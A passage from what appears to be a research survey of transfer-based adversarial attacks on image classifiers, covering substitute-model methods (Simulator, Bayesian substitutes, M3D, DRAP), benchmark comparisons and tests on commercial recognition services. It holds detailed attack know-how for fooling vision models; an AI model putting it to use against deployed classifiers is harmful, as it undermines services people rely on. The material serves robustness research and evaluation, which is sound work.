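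In ordinary training, a developer fits a network's weights to a sample of images and hopes that the network also works on new images. In the same way, a transfer attacker fits a perturbation to a sample of networks, the substitutes, and hopes that it also works on a new one, the victim. A perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of one substitute is overfitted, like a network that has memorised its training images.

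Fitting several substitutes at once can help because their errors partly cancel. In the example with two input values, averaging all the weight directions that fit the two labels gives the largest-margin fit.

In one respect, though, the comparison with ordinary training breaks down. A developer can usually draw training and test images from the same source, but an attacker chooses the substitutes and has no say over the victim. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, express this by splitting the attack's expected failure into two parts:

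$$R_T(x') = R_S(x') + \big[R_T(x') - R_S(x')\big]$$

Here R_S(x′) is the average failure of the altered image x′ over all the substitute networks the attacker might draw, and R_T(x′) is its average failure over all the victims the attacker might face. If an altered image fails on 10% of possible substitutes and 40% of possible victims, drawing more substitutes from the same source gives a better estimate of the 10% but does not narrow the 30-point gap.

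### The Simulator: learning to imitate quickly

An attacker who can make a few queries could use them to find out what kind of victim they are attacking. In 2021, Ma, Chen and Yong introduced a substitute for this purpose, called the Simulator, in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*. They trained it by meta-learning so that it could adapt to an unfamiliar victim using a few of the victim's responses.

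Ma and colleagues built their method around Bandits, an attack that needs no substitute. At each step, Bandits sends the victim a pair of slightly different images, uses the difference between the outputs to update a running estimate of the input gradient, and moves the image along that estimate. To collect training data, they ran Bandits against a pool of known networks (14 for the CIFAR datasets). They recorded 100 query pairs from each attack, along with the network's logits, and used each recording as one training task.

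For each task, a copy of the Simulator trains on the first 50 pairs for 12 updates. Ma and colleagues then measure its error on the other 50 pairs and adjust the Simulator's starting weights to lower this error, averaged over 30 tasks. Both steps use the same mean-squared loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|z_S(q_{i1})-z_N(q_{i1})\|^2+\|z_S(q_{i2})-z_N(q_{i2})\|^2\Big)$$

where qᵢ₁ and qᵢ₂ are the two images in query pair i, and z_S and z_N are the logits of the Simulator and the attacked network. The loss is ordinary output matching. What differs is the goal of the outer step, which favours starting weights from which a short period of imitation goes well, whether or not they already resemble any network.

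The attack sends all queries in the first ten steps to the victim and trains the Simulator on the outputs. After that, it queries the victim at every fifth step and the Simulator at the others, training the Simulator further after each new victim output. Even when it queries the Simulator, the attack still estimates gradients from pairs of outputs, although the attacker could compute the Simulator's gradient exactly.

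In untargeted attacks on four CIFAR-10 victims, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, the Simulator needed 248 to 779 queries per image on average, and Bandits needed 391 to 1,015. The Simulator's success rate was 0.1 to 3.1 points lower. When the limit was on the L2 norm of the whole change, both attacks always succeeded, and the Simulator needed 39% to 55% fewer queries. The largest reduction in Ma and colleagues' results is a factor of about two, although they claim "several orders of magnitude" in their abstract.

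Meta-learning accounts for only a small part of even this saving. The table gives the number of queries per image for one CIFAR-10 victim, a 272-layer PyramidNet, with a limit on the length of the change to the image.

| Who answers the queries | Average | Median | Most for any image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim only (Bandits) | 151 | 110 | – |
| Victim and an untrained network | 105 | 52 | 1,470 |
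| Victim and a network trained without meta-learning | 102 | 52 | 1,374 |
| Victim and the Simulator | 92 | 52 | 834 |

A network with no training before the attack would have saved 46 of the 59 queries saved per image. This is probably because Bandits keeps moving the image along its running estimate. The victim's early outputs shape that estimate, so the later steps can make progress even if the stand-in adds little. The equal medians suggest that meta-learning helps mainly with the difficult images.

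Targeted attacks depend more on the victim's outputs. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, success rose by 3 to 6 points when the attack queried the victim every third step instead of every fifth. With the more frequent queries, it succeeded more often than Bandits against all four victims.

The Simulator suits an attacker with few images. At 8/255 it averaged 478 queries per image across the four CIFAR-10 victims, so the 60,000 queries with which Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a substitute would cover about 125 images. This comparison is rough because the victims differed. Each Simulator also took 72 hours to train on a single graphics processor before any queries, but the attacker can reuse it on other victims.

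### Bayesian substitutes: attacking a distribution of weights

An attacker who cannot query the victim can still vary the substitute. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) replaces the substitute's fixed weights with a probability distribution. This distribution, called the posterior, gives more probability to weights that explain the training data better. If the victim's weights are plausibly another draw from it, a perturbation that works on most draws should also work on the victim.

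The attacker can't average over every possible set of weights, so the attack averages the loss over M random draws:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,w_i),\qquad w_i\sim\mathcal{N}(\hat w,\,\sigma^2 I)$$

In this simplest version, the distribution is a Gaussian centred on the weights ŵ of an ordinary trained network, with the same spread σ in every direction. Sampling a network from it means adding random noise to all the weights. An iterative attack can sample new networks at each step, so the perturbation can't overfit to a fixed set of them.

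Drawing networks this way needs no training, but the noise makes some of them worse at the task. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune the network at the centre for ten epochs so that the networks around it also classify well. Averaging the loss over many draws at every update would be slow, so they minimise the worst loss near the centre, as SAM does, but approximate the gradient differently.

They can also estimate the shape of the distribution with SWAG, an earlier method that records the weights at intervals during training and uses their average as the centre and their variation as the spread. The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent, averaged over six victims on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and ten on ImageNet at 8/255. The substitutes are a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50.

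| Substitute | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, BIM | ImageNet, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 30.51 | 43.06 | 27.12 |
| Random noise, no fine-tuning | 36.22 | 57.36 | 40.16 |
| Random noise and fine-tuning | 47.00 | 78.98 | 56.98 |
| Random noise, fine-tuning and SWAG | 50.74 | 83.38 | 62.44 |

With BIM on ImageNet, the full method raised the success rate from 27.69% to 91.33%. On CIFAR-10, random noise alone raised BIM's success rate by 14 points, a large gain for no further training. Fine-tuning added another 22 points. SAM improves transfer even when the attack uses a single set of weights, so some of the gain from fine-tuning probably comes from a better centre rather than from averaging over more networks.

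LGV, by Gubri and colleagues (2022), gets varied networks more directly. According to Li and colleagues, it continues training the substitute with a high, constant learning rate, saves the weights at intervals, and attacks the saved networks together. The saved networks differ because the high learning rate keeps the weights from settling. SWAG also records weights during training, but it fits a distribution to them, from which an attacker can draw any number of new networks.

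In Li and colleagues' tests with BIM, LGV reached 79.17% on CIFAR-10 and 72.28% on ImageNet, compared with 83.38% and 91.33% for the Bayesian substitute. Neither method queries the victim. The comparison doesn't show whether the unlimited draws or the different fine-tuning explains the gap. Both methods did better than attacks that did not change the substitute's weights. The best of those attacks, ILA++, which improves on the intermediate-level attack used with the auto-encoders, reached 62.89% on ImageNet.

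Variations on one network also beat a small group of different designs. Li and colleagues crafted adversarial images against four ordinary networks together (ResNet-50, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet), and these images fooled seven ImageNet victims 46.58% of the time on average. Images crafted against the Bayesian ResNet-50 alone fooled them 92.21% of the time, and adding a Bayesian MobileNet raised this only to 93.11%. However, all seven victims were convolutional networks, so a wider range of designs had little advantage in this test.

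### Minimising the largest disagreement

A perturbation that fools nine of ten plausible victim networks has an average success rate of 90%, but it never works if the actual victim is the tenth. In 2023, Zhao, Chu and colleagues, in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, considered the two plausible networks that disagree most rather than the average. Their method, M3D, is for targeted attacks and never queries the victim.

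Let H be the set of all classifiers that perform well on the task, and assume that it contains both the victim V and the substitute S. For a set of adversarial examples aimed at class t, the bound is

$$E(V,t)\;\le\;\hat E(S,t)+\sup_{h,h'\in H}\hat E(h,h')+\Omega$$

E(V, t) is the rate at which the victim fails to predict t, and Ê(S, t) is the same rate for the substitute, measured on the available examples. The supremum is the largest rate at which two classifiers in H disagree on these examples. Ω is a small term that accounts for the finite number of examples.

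The bound holds because whenever the victim misses the target class, either the substitute misses it too or the two models disagree. The attacker can't measure how often they disagree, but if both are in H, the rate is at most the highest between any two classifiers in H. If the substitute misses the target on 5% of the examples and no two classifiers in H disagree on more than 20%, the victim misses it on at most 25%, apart from Ω.

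The bound guarantees nothing if H includes every classifier that performs well on the task. For any such classifier, there is another that gives the same answer to every ordinary image and a different answer to every adversarial example. Both perform equally well on the task, so both belong to H, and their disagreement on adversarial examples is 100%. The bound is useful only if H is a much smaller set that still contains the victim, such as the networks that ordinary training would produce.

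In practice, Zhao and colleagues search for the largest disagreement with just two substitutes, D₁ and D₂, which have the same design and start from pretrained weights. A generator G turns each image into an adversarial example within the budget. The three networks train on

$$\min_G\; L_a + \max_{D_1,D_2}\big[L_d - L_c\big]$$

where L_a is the cross-entropy for the target class on both substitutes, L_d is the ℓ₁ distance between their outputs on the adversarial examples, and L_c is their cross-entropy on ordinary images with the correct labels. The substitutes try to disagree about the adversarial examples while still classifying ordinary images correctly. The generator tries to make both predict the target class and to remove their disagreement.

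In the imitation games of 2020, the generator was trained to produce images on which the substitute and the victim disagreed, because those were worth querying. M3D's generator makes the final adversarial examples, so it is instead trained to make all the models agree on them.

Zhao and colleagues trained on 49,950 ImageNet images and compared M3D with TTP, an earlier targeted generator. The table gives success rates in per cent at 16/255, averaged over four ordinary victims for each substitute design.

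| Substitute design | TTP | M3D |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 37.9 | 74.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.4 | 91.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.7 | 93.6 |

M3D helps most where TTP does worst, for instance with a VGG-19 substitute and a ResNet-152 victim (27.18% with TTP and 68.41% with M3D). The victims stopped predicting the original class about equally often with both methods, but they predicted the chosen class more often with M3D. This fits the pattern from ICTA, where a better substitute mainly helped targeted attacks once untargeted success was high.

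The ablation with ResNet-50 substitutes suggests that the disagreement term helps. Across the four victims, one fixed substitute averaged 77.6%, two trainable substitutes without the term averaged 80.4%, and adding the term raised the average to 93.6%. Against a victim trained on stylised pictures, which relies more on shape than on texture, the corresponding rates were 24.18%, 31.48% and 65.36%.

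The disagreement between two networks of one design is only a lower estimate of the largest disagreement in H, so reducing it need not lower the bound. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that M3D finds the largest disagreement. The method may work because the substitutes keep changing during training in a way that exposes whatever weakness the current adversarial examples have.

### Flat minima over diverse substitutes

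Zheng and colleagues combined several of these ideas in one bound and an attack based on it, DRAP, which doesn't query the victim either. If an attacker has K substitutes drawn independently from the distribution P_S and the victim comes from P_T, then with high probability

$$R_T(x')\;\le\;R_{\hat S}(x')+\Big[\max_{\|e\|\le\rho}R_{\hat S}(x'+e)-R_{\hat S}(x')\Big]+\frac{1}{c_1}D(P_T\|P_S)+c_2r+\varepsilon_K$$

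R_Ŝ is the average failure on the K substitutes. The square brackets contain the sharpness, which is how much worse the attack can become if the altered image moves a small distance e. D measures the discrepancy between substitutes and victims. It is computed only over perturbations whose average failure on the substitutes is at most r, because differences between models on other images don't affect the attack. The constants c₁ and c₂ allow a smaller weight on D in exchange for a larger multiple of r, and ε_K shrinks as the number of substitutes grows.

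Sharpness here describes how the loss changes with the image, while SAM looks for regions where the loss is flat with respect to the weights. If the victim's loss is a slightly shifted version of the substitute's, an altered image in the middle of a wide region where the attack works will probably still fool the victim, but one in a narrow region may not.

To lower the sharpness, DRAP finds, for each substitute, the small change e that most weakens the attack on it. It then computes the gradient at the changed image and uses that gradient to update the original adversarial example. RAP, the group's earlier method, found one change for all the substitutes together. Zheng and colleagues argue that substitutes with different weaknesses need different changes.

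They try to reduce the discrepancy by including different kinds of network (diversity between distributions) and many versions of each kind (diversity within a distribution). For the first, they use five designs, which cover ordinary and adversarially trained versions of both convolutional networks and transformers (with related designs). For the second, they continue training each network at a fairly high constant learning rate, as in LGV, here for 40 epochs, and save the weights after each epoch, which gives 200 substitutes. Weights from successive epochs aren't independent draws, so the theorem applies to them only approximately.

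The table gives attack success rates (%) on 31 ImageNet victims for DRAP and two of its 23 baselines. SIA randomly transforms different regions of the image during the attack, and AdaEA adjusts each substitute's weight. The perturbation budget was 4/255 for untargeted attacks and 16/255 for targeted attacks.

| Victims | Untargeted: SIA | Untargeted: AdaEA | Untargeted: DRAP | Targeted: SIA | Targeted: AdaEA | Targeted: DRAP |
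|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 82.9 | 53.8 | 80.3 | 62.0 | 34.6 | 77.6 |
| Ordinary transformers | 49.2 | 20.9 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 18.9 | 56.4 |
| Robust convolutional | 17.5 | 21.6 | 24.9 | 0.1 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Robust transformers | 12.8 | 19.7 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| All 31 | 45.1 | 31.6 | 46.2 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 43.5 |

In untargeted attacks, DRAP beats SIA by only about one point overall and does worse than SIA on both groups of ordinary victims. Its advantage is much clearer in targeted attacks. The untargeted success rates against robust victims probably include many images that they would have misclassified anyway, since plain BIM reached 14.6% and 11.9% against them in untargeted attacks but never succeeded in a targeted one.

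The baselines attacked the five original networks, while DRAP used 200. The ablations suggest that the additional networks matter more than the search for flat regions. Removing the sharpness term lowered DRAP's average untargeted success from 46.1% to 43.6%, still almost twice the 22.2% for BIM on the five networks. RAP rose from 25.4% on five networks to 43.9% when Zheng and colleagues adapted it to the diverse set, and CWA, which also looks for flat regions, rose from 34.5% to 44.9%.

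The sharpness term helped most against ordinary transformers, where removing it lowered the score by 6.3 points. By a rough count, it also raises the number of gradients that DRAP computes per image from 200 to about 1,075. That is close to the 1,000 needed for 200 steps of BIM on five networks, but preparing the substitutes takes another 200 epochs of training.

### When the victim is unlike the substitutes

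These bounds help only if the victim resembles the substitutes, and the attacker doesn't know whether it does. Zhao and colleagues assume this resemblance when they place the victim in H. Zheng and colleagues don't assume it, but their bound contains the discrepancy D, which nobody can compute without access to the victims. Yang and colleagues' lower bound from gradient similarity has the same limitation.

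In the simplest version of Zheng and colleagues' bound, D is the largest difference between average failure on victims and on substitutes, over all perturbations that work well on the substitutes. The difference for the attacker's own perturbation is one of these, so the bound holds by definition and adds no information about the victim. In the version that uses the KL divergence, D is infinite if some perturbation always fools the substitutes and sometimes fails on the victims.

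No theorem could avoid this limitation, because for every perturbation there is some accurate classifier that it doesn't fool. A bound can still show which quantities an attacker should try to control, and both of these bounds led to methods that worked. Experiments with unfamiliar victims are needed to find out how widely the methods work.

In those experiments, Li and colleagues' Bayesian ResNet-50 fooled convolutional victims 91.33% of the time, but four transformers only 22% to 44% of the time. It fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which has the same design as the substitute, 11.02% of the time, hardly more than the 9.26% for a substitute with fixed weights. Randomly varying an ordinary network's weights evidently doesn't produce anything like an adversarially trained network.

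M3D's targeted success also fell sharply when the victim was trained to resist larger changes. It was 67.13% against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a limit of 0.1 on the length of the change, and 4.10% when the limit was 0.5. On Google's commercial image classifier, whose design and training data were unknown, the target or a similar label was among the ten returned for 38% of M3D's images, averaged over five target classes, compared with 12% for TTP. This test was lenient, though, since "dog" counted as a success when the target was "bulldog".

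Adding the missing kind of network to the substitutes helps only partly. All of Zheng and colleagues' main attacks used two adversarially trained substitutes, but most of the baselines still had almost no targeted success on robust victims. AdaEA matched DRAP on those victims with five networks instead of 200, so how an attack balances its substitutes can matter as much as how many it uses. The 31 victims in these tests came from the same four families as the substitutes, which favours a method designed to cover those families.

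The Simulator is partly protected against a bad match with the victim because the victim still answers some of the queries. Ma and colleagues removed all ResNets from its training pool and then tested it on defended ResNet-50 victims. Against adversarially trained victims on three datasets, it used 12% to 21% fewer queries than Bandits, but its success rate was 2.5 to 9.3 percentage points lower.

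## Testing the methods under common conditions (2022–2026)

Success rates from different papers can't be combined into one ranking, because the same method can score very differently between tests. For example, DaST, which trains its substitute on generated pictures, has an untargeted success rate on CIFAR-10 of 32.45% in *Delving into Data* (Wang and colleagues, 2021) and 64.22% in the 2024 comparison by Meng and colleagues. Both tests used PGD with a budget of 8/255, and in both the attacker saw the victim's probabilities.

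The victim was a VGG-16 in 2021 and a ResNet-34 in 2024. DaST reached 53.29% when Meng and colleagues also ran it against a VGG-16, so the victim's design explains about 11 of the 32 points. Several other differences could explain the remaining 21. Meng and colleagues allowed every method two million queries, while *Delving into Data* reports its training length as 150 epochs. The 2021 substitute was a VGG-13, and Zhou and colleagues had found that changing DaST's substitute could change its success rate by tens of points. Each group also trained its own victims and its own version of DaST.

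The 2021 rate covers only images the victim had classified correctly. If the 2024 rate covered all images, the victim's ordinary mistakes would account for less than four points of the gap.

No fixed correction would reconcile the two papers' results. The table shows DaST's untargeted PGD success rate (%) for cases where both papers used the same dataset and victim design.

| Dataset and victim | Victim returns | 2021 | 2024 |
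|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Probabilities | 32.45 | 53.29 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Probabilities | 26.18 | 47.40 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Labels | 17.27 | 36.57 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | Probabilities | 28.81 | 16.11 |

DaST does better in the 2024 tests on both CIFAR datasets but worse on TinyImageNet. The papers also report opposite effects of hard labels on CIFAR-10. In 2021, hard labels lowered DaST's success against all three victims by 13 to 25 points, but in 2024 they raised it slightly, from 64.22% to 67.72%.

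### Choices that move a result

Giving every method the same number of queries is fairer than copying published scores, but the ranking may hold only at that number. In experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Data-Free Model Extraction* performed far worse than their method at 250,000 queries but nearly matched it when given many more. Plotting success against the number of queries would show both the initial gap and how it narrows.

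The choice of networks matters as much. In the 2024 comparison, DaST's success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 26.48% against GoogLeNet to 64.22% against ResNet-34. *Delving into Data* varied the substitute, and its method's success rate against VGG-16 ranged from 39.78% with AlexNet to 49.28% with ResNet-18. That 9.5-point difference is about as large as the method's lead over DaST.

Many laboratory tests also let the attacker train on the victim's own training images. When Meng and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, using these images instead of generated ones raised ICTA's targeted success by only about five points. A substitute trained on the real images with plain squared error did worse than LCA with generated images, so sharing the victim's data doesn't guarantee a better attack.

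Two attacks with the same ε may change an image by different amounts. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) found that transfer was much more strongly correlated with the overall size of the change (its L2 norm) than with the largest single change. Comparisons should therefore report both.

An attack's success rate also depends on which images count. Suppose a victim misclassifies 10% of unaltered images, and an attack misleads it on 40% of the rest. The success rate is 40% if only the correctly classified images count, but 46% if all images count and the victim still misclassifies the original 10%.

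Finally, an experimenter may choose the weight of a penalty, or when to stop training, by checking which choice produces adversarial examples that fool the victim most often. An attacker without access to the victim couldn't do this. It also inflates the reported success rate, because the best score is partly due to chance. If ten settings all have a true success rate of 50% and the experimenter tests each on a separate sample of 200 images, the best of them will score about 55% on average. Choosing the settings on other networks, and using the victim only for the final test, avoids both problems.

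### Isolating the effect of a loss

An experimenter can test whether a new loss helps by training two substitutes that differ only in the loss. Both should have the same architecture, starting weights and number of updates, and should train on the same stored images and victim outputs. The attack, victims and test images should also be the same. Each loss needs more than one run, since repeated runs in Zhang and colleagues' smoothness experiments differed by three or four points.

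If the new loss needs extra queries, the comparison substitute should get the same number to use for something else. Meng and colleagues ran this kind of control by replacing the displaced points with unrelated clean images.

A loss that also trains a generator needs two tests. The first compares the losses on stored pictures, and the second compares them on pictures from generators trained with each loss, within the same query budget. Any additional gain in the second test comes from better pictures.

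Researchers should report agreement, gradient similarity and transfer separately, because a method can improve one without the others. Meng and colleagues perturbed sample images in random directions and measured how much the substitute's class regions overlapped with the victim's. On TinyImageNet, the overlap was 0.57 for the method of Zhang, Li and colleagues and 0.55 for Dynamic Substitute Training, but untargeted PGD succeeded 65.01% of the time with the first and 33.52% with the second. Random directions rarely resemble the direction of an attack, so this overlap is weak evidence about gradient similarity.

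### A common benchmark for retrained substitutes

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and tests them under one protocol. Most attacks use a ResNet-50 substitute, 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. The victims are four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. One defence is an adversarially trained network, another uses randomised smoothing (a vote over noisy copies of the image), and the other three are designed to clean the image before classifying it.

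The benchmark includes several ways of training or adjusting the substitute that are new here:

- QAA simulates the rounding in networks that store their numbers at low precision.
- MTA trains a substitute so that adversarial examples computed on it raise the loss of other, already trained networks.
- Model Alignment fine-tunes the substitute to make the same predictions as an independently trained "witness" network.
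- AWT adjusts the substitute's weights during the attack to make its loss smoother and the attack's maxima flatter.
- DRA fine-tunes the substitute's input gradient to match the gradient of the data distribution for each class, so that an attack moves a picture away from where pictures of its class are common.

The published averages include ResNet-50 as a victim, which favours methods that keep ResNet-50 as the substitute. The table excludes ResNet-50 as a victim and gives the average untargeted success rate (%) for each kind of victim. All rows use BIM with momentum, where each step partly follows the direction of earlier steps.

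| Substitute | Three convolutional victims | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| MTA | 80.4 | 28.9 | 37.2 |
| QAA | 83.8 | 32.1 | 30.4 |
| AGS (contrastive training) | 84.8 | 33.5 | 48.2 |
| Dark surrogate (soft targets) | 88.1 | 45.4 | 45.9 |
| Model Alignment | 90.6 | 59.2 | 51.0 |
| AWT | 89.5 | 74.5 | 60.5 |
| DRA | 96.5 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

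Against convolutional victims, all seven methods improve greatly on the ordinary substitute, and their results fall within 16 points of one another. Against transformers, their results span 53 points, and MTA gains only 6 points over the ordinary substitute. Testing only on convolutional victims would have hidden most of these differences.

The benchmark's success rates include images the victim would have misclassified anyway, which inflates the figures for some defences. Against the adversarially trained network, plain BIM scored 39.7%, and every other method in the table except DRA scored between 40% and 51%. The network probably misclassifies nearly 40% of the images without an attack. DRA scored 70.8%, well above that level.

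Success rates for targeted attacks are harder to inflate in this way. SASD-WS trains the substitute with sharpness-aware minimisation and distillation, and approximates an ensemble of pruned networks. Its targeted success rate averaged 38.0% against the transformers and reached 76.3% against one of the image-cleaning defences, but stayed below 1% against the other four defences. The Bayesian substitute of Li and colleagues showed the same pattern, with corresponding rates of 40.7%, 56.8% and less than 1%.

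A better attack can matter as much as a better substitute. OPS computes gradients on many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute, it reached 94.8% against the transformers and 82.0% against the defences. According to the benchmark, different kinds of method shouldn't be ranked together, because an attacker can combine them. The benchmark didn't test combinations, so it doesn't show how much retraining the substitute would add to OPS.

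It also recommends saving adversarial examples as image files before testing them, since saving rounds each colour value to a whole number. It warns that newer published ResNet weights come from training with stronger augmentation and are more robust, so two papers that both attack "ResNet-50" may be attacking different networks.

### Smaller budgets and stricter tests

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a budget of 16/255 may make transfer look better than it is. Such a large change, they say, can damage an image enough to mislead many networks, even if the networks share no particular weakness. Their main test lowers the budget to 4/255. It uses the attack code released with the benchmark and 500 images that every network in the comparison had classified correctly. The table gives average success rates in per cent against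 a newer convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) and two transformers. All the attacks start from an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| AWT | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 |

OPS did best of the seven attacks in all three tests. Even at 16/255, the rates in these tests are lower than in the benchmark. AWT fooled the Swin transformer 46.4% of the time, compared with 81.3% in the benchmark. The benchmark counted different images from these tests and may have used a different version of the victim.

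The fall in success at 4/255 shows that the attacks depend on a large budget, but not that their success at 16/255 came from general damage to the image. In the first-order approximation, an attack with a gradient similarity of 0.2 raises the victim's loss as much at 16/255 as a white-box attack would at 3.2/255. At 4/255 it matches a white-box attack at only 0.8/255, so even a direction shared by the substitute and the victim would lose most of its effect. PGD's 6.2% success rate at 16/255 also shows that a large change is not enough by itself.

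The targeted results also need careful interpretation, because Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran the attack for only 10 steps, while the benchmark used 300. AWT reached the chosen class on its own substitute only 13.6% of the time, so its zero success rate against the victims is partly due to the attack failing on the substitute.

Their evidence on the choice of substitute is stronger. At 16/255, plain PGD on an adversarially trained Swin transformer fooled four ordinary victims 78.5% of the time, more than OPS achieved from the ordinary ResNet-50. At 4/255, PGD examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time, and examples from the ordinary model fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time. These results support the earlier explanation for the conflicting findings on robust substitutes, that they help against ordinary victims when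 the budget is large relative to the substitutes' own defence.

For robust victims, they also divide the transfer rate by the white-box rate on the same victim. PGD examples from a robust ResNet-50 fooled a robust vision transformer 8.4% of the time at 4/255, but even a direct attack on that transformer succeeded only 42.0% of the time. The transfer attack was one fifth as successful as the direct one.

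Transfer can also be high at 4/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed adversarial examples against a diffusion model that cleans the image, followed by an ordinary ResNet-50. The examples had an average success rate of 80.4% against the same ResNet-50 across eight other cleaning methods and no cleaning. When they computed the examples with a simple averaging filter instead of the diffusion model, the rate was 41.2%. They kept the classifier the same to isolate the effect of the cleaning method, so these rates don't apply to a victim with an unknown classifier.

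### Irregular effects on commercial classifiers

The victims in these benchmarks are published research networks. Mao and colleagues instead tested four commercial image-recognition services whose designs and training data they didn't know. They combined different substitutes, training data and attacks into 180 settings. For each of two tasks, object recognition and gender classification, they tested every setting on the same 200 images.

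Commercial services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels differ from those of the substitute. Mao and colleagues therefore mapped the labels to each other by hand and accepted only those that met a minimum confidence set for each service. They counted an object image as misclassified if no accepted label fitted its original class, and as matched if an accepted label fitted the class that the substitute gave to the altered image. Averaged over settings, misclassification rates ranged from 6.4% to 23.2% across the services, and matching rates from 2.9% to 10.0%. Both rates cover every image submitted, so they may include mistakes that the services would have made on the unaltered images.

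Changes to the substitute had small effects that varied with the task. Adversarial training raised misclassification of objects by about 1 percentage point but lowered attack success on gender classification by about 2 points. Pretraining on a large dataset lowered misclassification of objects by 1.8 points and raised attack success on gender classification by 1.3 to 1.9 points.

The effects also depended on one another. Augmentation raised misclassification of objects by 1.4 points when the substitute was a ResNet-18 without pretraining. Pretraining cancelled this gain, and with a ResNet-50 the gain became a small loss. No network design was best overall, and Mao and colleagues concluded that neither the simplest nor the deepest substitute was reliably best.

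This doesn't contradict Demontis and colleagues, who found that simpler substitutes transferred better. They measured complexity by how much the loss varied, while Mao and colleagues counted layers and weights, and a deep network can have a smooth loss.

The interactions are irregular but explain very little of the variation in these results. In the regression for misclassified objects, which service was attacked accounted for 64.5% of the variation. Adding pretraining and the type of training data raised this to 65.6%, and adding the attack raised it to 89.9%. Depth and all the interactions added only 0.3 points. However, the substitutes were all ordinary classifiers with standard variations in training. The study did not test soft targets from a teacher, sharpness-aware minimisation or input penalties, which had much larger effects on research networks.
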